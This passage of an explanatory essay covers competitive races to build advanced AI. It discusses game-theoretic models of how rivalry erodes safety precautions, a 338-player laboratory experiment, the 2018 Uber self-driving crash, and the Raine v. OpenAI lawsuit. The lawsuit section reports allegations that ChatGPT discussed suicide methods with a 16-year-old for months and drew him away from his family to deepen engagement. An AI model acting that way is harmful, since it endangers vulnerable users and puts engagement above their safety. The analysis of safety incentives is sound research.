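- People gradually hand power to AI systems in order to stay competitive.

Solving misalignment would remove only the first of the five risks. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. Perfect alignment would reduce it to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The real risks may well be related, and aligned AI might help people manage the other four. But those four also require treaties, laws and stronger institutions, which take time, and a race encourages secrecy that makes public debate difficult.

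Racing could undermine the technical work as well. A test that reveals a dangerous system is useful only if the developer can then stop, which is hard in a close race. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers get each new generation of systems sooner but have half as long to study it before the next one arrives.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of the race would dominate every other country. An AI system at the 30th level of capability might let its owner dominate a country stuck at the 15th, but not one at the 29th. A country that fell behind could also try to steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre training its successor.

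### The best reply from supporters of racing

Most of the five dangers exist whoever wins the race. Advocates of racing usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did, according to the forum post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. If they're right, American restraint would leave those dangers in place and put another government in charge of handling them.

Within its limits, the payoff table supports this reply, because racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0 against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and they note that the table leaves out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival.

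A bigger problem appears in an earlier version of their table, which accounts for the dangers of racing and a smaller prize but not for the benefits of cooperation. If B holds back, A gets 3 whether it races or not. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that B will race, yet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Holding back becomes the better choice only in the final table, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. So their case depends heavily on how well rivals can cooperate or deter each other, and the arguments about danger aren't enough on their own.

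Supporters of racing also don't have to believe that AGI would let anyone rule the world. The forum post *China won't win the AI race* suggests that a gradual economic and military advantage might be an even stronger reason to race. Its writer calls the argument for racing "sloppy" and thinks states should do what they can to coordinate their way out of a race. But a government that expects to remain independent can still reasonably worry about falling far behind a hostile neighbour.

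### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement is over whether rivals would slow down if one developer or country did. In the example of the careful leader, Birch's risk stayed at 20% when Alder held back. If Birch instead used the extra time for testing and cut its risk to 14%, Alder would raise the total risk from 14% to 17% by racing. The forum post *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei, argues that the entente strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too and that both sides will then cut corners. China's behavior while American companies speed ahead can't settle how it would act if they slowed down.

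The two sides also disagree about how long a lead would last. Writers in Lawfare who reject the race metaphor argue that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often helps competitors catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Suppose Alder is 12 months ahead of Birch and needs nine months for safety work, so it can finish the work and still be first. If Birch steals a model and cuts the gap to three months, Alder has to choose between finishing the work and staying ahead. AI that improves itself might widen a lead faster than rivals could copy it, but such rapid progress would also make it harder for the leader to stay in control. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what they would do with a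 lead of a year or two before their rivals caught up.

A long lead doesn't make AI safer if the leader uses it to get further ahead. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to align superintelligent AI. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the company reportedly broke that promise, and that it disbanded the team in 2024. One company's conduct is limited evidence about the others, but OpenAI is among those arguing for an American lead. The AI Action Plan raises a similar doubt about governments because it calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from regulating AI. If the United States won by dropping rules that made its developers careful, the leader would be a democracy, but there would be less reason to expect it to be careful.

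## Models and experiments on whether competition makes developers less careful

When developers in a race decide how careful to be, each has to guess what the others will do. Game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, can show what would follow if developers had certain aims and certain information, so its conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Experiments add some evidence of what people do when given similar incentives.

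### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later papers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

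Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In this model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution, because it would win anyway and taking fewer would only make a disaster more likely. All the risk in the model therefore comes from the race.

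Now suppose that only Alder and Birch are competing, that each knows the other's capability, and that Alder is ahead by *D*. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what Birch could gain by becoming completely reckless. If Alder chooses safety *s*, Birch has two options:

- **Let Alder win.** Alder's AI works with probability *s*, and Birch values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to Birch.
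- **Overtake.** Birch must make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so this option is worth almost *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is better for Birch if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. Birch therefore overtakes Alder if Alder is any safer than *D*/*e*, while being less safe than that adds risk for Alder without any benefit. So Alder chooses *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*), which means total safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

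The two teams could arrive at this point through a series of small cuts to safety. Suppose Alder's lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and both teams start with total safety, which is 1. Letting Alder win is worth 0.5 to Birch, while overtaking is worth almost 0.8, so Birch cuts its safety to just below 0.8. Alder regains the lead with a small cut, Birch cuts again, and they continue until Alder's safety is 0.4 and Birch's is 0.2. Birch stops there because winning would require safety below 0.2 and so be worth less than 0.2, while letting Alder win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

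With Alder's lead fixed at 0.2, enmity makes a large difference:

| Enmity | Alder's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leading team when everyone's capability is known. The model assumes that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so the percentages aren't forecasts. Every team in it also has the same preferences, so it can't be used to test the argument that the world would be safer if an unusually careful developer led.

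### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is low, skill matters little compared with willingness to skip precautions, which makes the race more dangerous.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, extra teams add to the danger because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between first and second is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five.

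Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. Ignorance of one's own capability is less odd than it sounds. AI researchers may know exactly what staff and equipment they have without knowing how hard the problem is. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
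|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Competition is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because a team then can't tell whether it needs to reduce its safety precautions to win. A small reduction would only slightly improve its chance of winning, and the team would regret it if it was going to win anyway. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak teams become reckless and strong teams can be careful, so a reckless team can win only if every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, even a very strong leader reduces its precautions when the second team is close behind.

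Armstrong and colleagues summarise this by saying that more information increases the danger, but they acknowledge the exception in the last row of the table. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know about each other than if each knows only about itself.

Adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. When each team knows only its own capability, the maximum capability is 5, and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would be useful only in very specific situations.

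*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent economic model in which dividing an industry among more firms also makes it more dangerous. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

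### When the leader can lose

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager call two of Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions extreme. One is that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. The other is that only the winner's precautions matter. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), relaxes both assumptions.

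The new model adds luck through a number called "decisiveness", *m*. When two states compete, the one with the higher score has a 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)) chance of winning, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning. If *m* is 5, the same lead gives 73%, and if *m* is 20, it gives 98%. If *m* is infinite, the leader is certain to win and the model is the same as the earlier one.

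Decisiveness affects how much a developer gains by cutting corners. Suppose two developers are evenly matched and one cuts its safety by 0.2. At a decisiveness of 1, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points, which may not be worth the extra risk of disaster, but at 20 it rises by 48 points.

This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are "weakly more dangerous", meaning at least as dangerous, under most parameter values. They prove that if states know only their own capabilities, or nobody's, risk always rises with decisiveness unless risk is zero. If all capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at infinite decisiveness than when the outcome depends almost entirely on luck. In the 2022 draft's simulations of races with public capabilities, risk rises sharply with decisiveness but falls slightly between a decisiveness of 20 and infinity.

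Nobody knows how decisive a race to build AGI would be. Emery and colleagues suggest that it would be highly decisive if developers could build AGI just by applying more computing power to known methods, and less so if they needed new ideas. In the model, developers have less reason to gamble with safety in the second case, even though it seems less predictable and therefore more alarming.

Decisiveness also changes the earlier conclusion about secrecy. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, but those who learn they are close cut corners. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Even at infinite decisiveness, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show that the risk under the two conditions differs by no more than a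 tenth of a percentage point for these values. So the models provide no strong general reason for developers to hide their progress, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

The other change lets the loser's precautions matter as well. This seems realistic for AI, since a company that comes second may still release a dangerous product. Suppose that enmity is 0.9, neither developer knows any capabilities, and each would choose a safety level of 0.6 if only the winner's precautions counted. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, the formula in the 2022 draft cuts that level by 45%, to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 67%. Safety falls because each developer bears less of the consequence of its own carelessness when half the outcome depends on the other. When capabilities differ and developers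 know it, a second problem is that the loser is often the weaker developer, which has more reason to cut corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its own missiles quickly instead of giving up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model's prediction that a state will take more risk if it thinks it is weak but can't see its rival's true position.

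But the model wasn't designed to predict how many missiles a state would build, and a state can build more missiles without testing them less carefully. There is also only one main example for each of the four combinations of gap (small or large) and information (private or public), and each example was chosen to illustrate the theory.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, is a closer match. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The project was rushed partly out of fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project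 kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The race may therefore explain why the project began in a hurry, but not all of the risks it took later.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

In the models described so far, each developer makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn about a technology over many periods. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster, and a disaster hurts the rival as well. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology always works and is perfectly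 safe, so a state has a reason to wait.

A state's choice depends on how much it knows compared with its rival, how much extra danger comes with extra power, and how much it would mind losing. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −*e* if it loses, and 0 if it wins, where *e* is again called enmity and is always less than 1. In this model, higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster. Better safety technology sometimes increases that risk, because states may respond to it by taking more risks (*risk compensation*).

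In a simplified example with invented numbers, state A makes one attempt to win before state B can finish. A's cautious version has a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster. Its powerful version has a 70% chance of winning, and its chance of disaster depends on how good A's engineers are. If A doesn't win and there is no disaster, B wins safely. A's expected loss is the chance of disaster plus *e* times the chance that B wins, and A picks the version with the smaller expected loss.

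| Enmity | Disaster risk of the powerful version | Expected loss, cautious version | Expected loss, powerful version | Risk A actually takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.185 | 0.195 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.185 | 0.174 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0.320 | 0.240 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 0.320 | 0.228 | 12% |

At an enmity of 0.3, the world becomes more dangerous when A's engineers make the powerful version safer, because A switches to it from the cautious version. The engineers would have to get the powerful version's risk below 5% to leave everyone better off than before. At an enmity of 0.6, A would have used the powerful version anyway, so the same improvement reduces the risk.

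The full model has similar thresholds. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version available has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed, both states deploy it at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and both states deploy their most powerful versions only if they are tied. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and both states deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. So cutting the risk of each attempt from 21% to 19% raises the overall chance that the race ends in disaster.

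This result is also optimistic, because the model often has several equilibria and Stafford and colleagues consider the one with the lowest risk of disaster. In some cases, states hold back only if each expects the other to do so, and real rivals might fail to coordinate.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes safer as a known lead grows. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind can still win by deploying the technology it has, so the effect of the gap depends on enmity and on how good that technology is. If enmity is high and the inferior technology has a decent chance of success, the state takes the risk of deploying it. Catching up would make it more cautious, because it could then achieve the same performance with a version it understood better. If enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the state holds back unless it catches up, so a close race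 is more dangerous than an uneven one.

The leader may deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. The leader could then be rushing out of concern for safety as well as a wish to win.

Stafford and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. It might suggest that other countries should help the laggard to catch up or the leader to pull away, but they say that reducing enmity may work better. They find similar patterns when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when more than two states compete, and when even the highest level of knowledge carries some risk. These are all changes to the same model, and none is a test against how real states behave.

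### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online, matched them in pairs, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

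A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round. It earned 2.4 units of experimental money if the opponent chose Safe and 2 if the opponent chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

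Choosing Unsafe development carried the risk of a setback, in which a player who won or tied lost all earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. For example, a player in the 60% treatment who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

These rules make taking a small risk very profitable. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe. Each earns 9 units plus half the prize, or 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once and the other doesn't respond, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units. Even in the 90% treatment, the risk of losing everything is only 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99 units. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, each has an expected payoff of only (50 + 18) ×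 0.1 = 6.8 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to make more Safe choices when the maximum risk was higher, and they expected general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% treatments. They later added a 10% treatment. The estimates suggested less Unsafe play at 60% and 90% than at 10%, but those differences weren't significant after the first round.

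They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The strongest predictor was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high (coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640 in the two fullest analyses). For example, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would become about 65%. These figures are for participants who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were level with their opponent.

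The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in the analysis that accounted for first-round choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) in the one that didn't. It also depended on the participant's own previous choice. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates instead link a larger lead to slightly more Unsafe choices.

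Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, though the result was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. The first choice may reflect something about a person that the separate risk task did not capture.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so repeating the experiment would be valuable. They warn that the results don't establish that one player's choice caused the next. The players' whole history affects both choices, so a pair might get into a reckless habit for a reason that neither the last move nor the gap captures.

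Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. Players could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy their opponent's last move. When success strongly influenced which strategies spread, always choosing Unsafe did best at a 10% maximum risk, starting with Unsafe and then copying did best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying did best at 90%. These results reproduced the broad pattern in the experiment, but the closest match came when success had little influence. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing what participants did, so the match doesn't independently confirm their explanation.

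### The assumptions behind the results

In all the models, a race can make developers less careful. The size of this effect depends on the assumptions about the prize, the cost of safety and who suffers from a disaster.

In the experiment, a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize. Suppose instead that players shared the 100 units in proportion to their progress and the other rules stayed the same. In the 90% treatment, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would get about 51 units of the prize. After allowing for the 10% risk of a setback, the player's expected total would be about 56 units, less than the 59 from choosing Safe throughout. Competition for shares of a market might therefore encourage much less recklessness than competition for a single prize. Whether the single prize seems realistic depends on whether one expects the first AGI to let its owner dominate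 the world or expects customers to keep several AI companies in business.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, but some precautions may barely affect performance. Suppose safety work lowers performance only above a safety level of 0.5, half the maximum. With Alder ahead by 0.2 and enmity at 1, Alder can choose a safety level of 0.7 without letting Birch overtake, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. Safety work that improved a product's performance would further weaken the conflict between safety and performance. The teams in the model also know exactly how much safety their precautions provide, while real developers may not know which precautions work.

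Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that a disaster hurts everyone. This gives Birch a reason to overtake a careless Alder, because if Alder won, Birch would suffer from Alder's mistakes too. If a disaster hurt only the winner, losing would be worth 1 − *e* to Birch however careless Alder was, and Birch would overtake only if Alder's safety was above *D* + 1 − *e*. With a lead *D* of 0.2 and enmity *e* of 0.5, Alder could then choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4 without being overtaken, which would cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 30%.

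The model also assumes that the developer cares fully about a disaster it causes. It leaves out the fact that companies can be careless because they bear only part of the harm from their accidents, even when they have no competitors. Its figures therefore can't show what share of real risk comes from competition.

### What a laboratory game can show

The experiment shows that many people will choose a risky option when it helps them beat someone else, even if they could lose everything they have earned. It also suggests that they respond to what a rival has just done. Fernández Domingos and Han cite similar findings from older experiments on contests, where people often took more risks when doing so improved their relative performance, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took a larger share. Those results also varied with the rules and with participants' previous wins and losses.

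It is hard to say how far these results apply to companies and states. A company has lawyers, engineers and a board who may disagree, and a reputation that outlasts one race. Its managers may face regulators after an accident. They also usually can't see how safely a rival has behaved recently, whereas the participants saw this after every round. A state may have even less information and far more at stake. Some of these differences would make an organisation more cautious than a person playing for experimental money, but others could make it less cautious.

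Players who chose Unsafe in the experiment also could lose only their own earnings, so the results don't show how people behave when their recklessness endangers everyone.

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, which is its most important limitation for questions about the race. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger of unsafe development but kept the competition the same, so they couldn't compare racing with not racing. A more direct test would randomly assign some participants to develop the technology alone, with the same rewards for speed and the same risks. If those participants chose Safe much more often than participants with rivals, competition would be the likely reason. If they chose Unsafe just as often, the reward for speed would be enough to explain the unsafe choices.

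## How far actual harms can be traced to the race

An experimenter can give some players a rival and others none, but a real injury happens only once. Anyone who wants to blame the race for it has to work backwards, and needs four things:

1. evidence of a competitive motive, such as a message that names a rival
2. a decision that the motive changed, such as the length of a test
3. a link from that decision to the harm
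4. a reason to think the harm would have been less likely without the competition

Even when each step is likely, the chance that the race made the difference can be much lower. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure that Alder's managers cancelled the medical tests because of Birch. Suppose also that the tests had a 70% chance of catching the error about blood thinners, and that Alder then had a 90% chance of correcting it before the man asked his question. The chance that the race made the difference is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%.

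The quality of the evidence also matters. An allegation is one side's claim, an admission is what the accused company has acknowledged, and a finding is what a court or official investigator has concluded after weighing the evidence. Though nobody has cross-examined the unnamed employees who give interviews, their accounts can be more revealing than any of these.

### A race or ordinary profit-seeking

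Tracing a harm to the race requires evidence that a developer without rivals would have acted differently. Evidence that a company put profit before safety isn't enough, since a monopolist can be careless too.

The timing of a decision can help show whether the race caused it. If Alder's managers bring the launch forward in the week they hear about Birch, rivalry is the likely reason. It probably isn't if they cut the tests in the week a bank refuses them a loan. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists several reasons why a company may take too little care even without a competitor. It may own too little to pay for the damage it causes, expect a government rescue, be short of money or have overconfident managers.

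The race can lead people to cut corners even when they aren't thinking about competitors. If investors threaten to close a company because a rival is ahead, an engineer who skips a test may be thinking only about keeping a job. The race is still a cause, but it is hard to trace, because the company's emails may not mention the rival and the investors might have closed a loss-making company anyway.

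### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's emergency brake had been disabled, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute partly to engineers' fear of looking bad beside competitors. The public evidence only partly supports that explanation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the test operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

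The board listed three failings at Uber as contributing causes: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and too few safeguards against the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

None of the board's 19 findings mentions competition, but competition could still have contributed. A poor safety culture itself has causes, and the board was mainly trying to establish what had failed and how to prevent a repeat.

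Uber had made three separate decisions that left the car with less protection:

| Decision | Uber's explanation | Bearing on the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving | The two systems' radars might interfere with each other | Tests suggest that a standard Volvo might have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed |
| Restrict hard braking by Uber's own software | False alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres | The car did not brake hard when it recognised the emergency |
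| Put one operator in each car instead of two | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could test more cars | Nobody else was in the car to watch the road |

The second decision, which has received the most attention, may have mattered less than it seems. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased her previous movements from its calculations, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, the software then delayed braking for one second to give the operator time to take over, and allowed hard braking after that only if it could prevent the collision entirely.

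The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, travelling at 43 miles per hour. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately at the software's maximum force would have reduced the speed of impact from 39 to about 17 miles per hour. But the software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so even with immediate braking the car would have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. Recognising her earlier would have made a much larger difference. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and didn't hit her.

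The best evidence of a competitive motive comes from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. The employees described pressure to catch up with competitors, but their more specific complaint was about pleasing Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The unit's leaders feared that he would cancel the project and planned to take him on a demonstration ride in about April 2018.

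In November 2017, Uber's product team asked engineers to aim for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a public demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. The timing looks suspicious, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses might also give a smoother ride. But the engineers gave safety as their reason, writing that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers if neither those drivers nor the operator reacted in time. Uber similarly told investigators that it wanted to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018).

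Rivalry may explain why the leaders were so anxious, because Uber seemed slow only in comparison with Waymo, Google's self-driving company. News reports had suggested closing the project because it was so far behind. Business Insider also cited New York Times reporting that Uber's cars struggled to travel 13 miles without an operator intervening, a much poorer record than Waymo's.

Yet the project also cost about $600 million a year, and Uber was already losing large sums. Khosrowshahi might have considered cancelling it even if no other company had been developing self-driving cars. According to Fortune (2018), Uber planned to start a self-driving service in Arizona by December and hoped eventually to end its losses by no longer paying drivers. A taxi company would want to save that money even if it had no competitors.

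The decision to use one operator per car is the clearest link between rivalry and Herzberg's death. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles Uber could log with each pair of drivers. The industry treated miles driven as a measure of progress, so a company that was behind had a strong reason to want more. The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. But saving wages is also a reason to use fewer people, and neither the NTSB's findings nor the documents Business Insider described give a rival as the reason for the change.

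Days before Uber's fatal self-driving car crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, warned the company's executives about safety problems in an email, as Corbett reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018). The email doesn't show why the unit was in a hurry, but it makes it harder to argue that competition made the crash unavoidable.

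Rivalry therefore probably added to the pressure on Uber's engineers, but there is little direct evidence that it changed any of the three decisions. The braking decision has the best evidence of pressure for a quick success, but a weaker link to the death than the decision to switch off the Volvo's own system. Uber gave a technical reason for switching that system off, and after the crash it solved the problem by changing the frequency of its radars.

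### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that the company knowingly put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot.

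They also make a much more specific claim about competition, alleging that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, one day before Google was due to present its Gemini model, according to PPC Land. This "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the complaint, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025). Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, from an advocacy group's news site, reports the family's claim that OpenAI had planned to launch in late 2024 and spent only seven days on testing. Tech Policy Press reported that the family also alleges Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to probe the model for dangerous behaviour.

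If this is true, the evidence of a race is much better than in the Uber case. A company without rivals might hurry to start earning money, but it would have no reason to choose the day before Google's presentation. OpenAI also allegedly changed its plan after news about a rival. The launch did come one day before Google's event, which is consistent with the allegation but doesn't show what testing OpenAI would otherwise have done.

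OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses the dangers of its models, later acknowledged that the testing process had been squeezed, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. This admission covers only part of the second step of the test, and it doesn't establish why time was short or whether more testing would have saved anyone.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company attributes the death at least partly to his "misuse" or "improper use" of the product, which it says broke its terms of service. It also says he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing and said Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The two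 sides therefore disagree about what led directly to the death, as well as about the role of competition.

The link between the launch date and Raine's death is the weakest part of the argument about the race. Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, four months after the launch, and died nearly 11 months after it. OpenAI could have continued testing and changed the model in the meantime. If it had launched GPT-4o in late 2024 instead, the model would still have been available in 2025, when he began asking about methods of suicide. So a later launch alone would probably not have protected him. OpenAI would also have had to use the extra time to find out how the model behaves over months of conversation with someone in distress, and then act on what it found.

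In October 2025, the family changed its case in a way that affects whether the harm can be traced to the race. It now accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of negligence, citing evidence that the company disabled two suicide-prevention measures, according to Daily Citizen's *ChatGPT Parent Company Allegedly Dismantled Safety Protocols Before Teen’s Death*. The earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm.

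If the new allegation is right, it strengthens the link between OpenAI's conduct and the death, but not necessarily the link between the race and the death. It makes the shortened tests less important, because a company doesn't need a longer test to discover a change it made on purpose. The motive may be different too. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family describes a chatbot that drew Raine away from his relatives "in the pursuit of deeper engagement". A monopolist could also profit from keeping people talking to its chatbot, although the threat of losing them to a competitor might increase the temptation.

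Other families have made the same claim about Google. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother whose daughter died in July 2025 alleges that Altman compressed months of testing into a week because he feared OpenAI was falling behind. Several lawsuits about one launch do not independently confirm why it happened on that date, especially when the same organisations helped to bring them.

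No court had decided the matter by the start of December 2026. In February, a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

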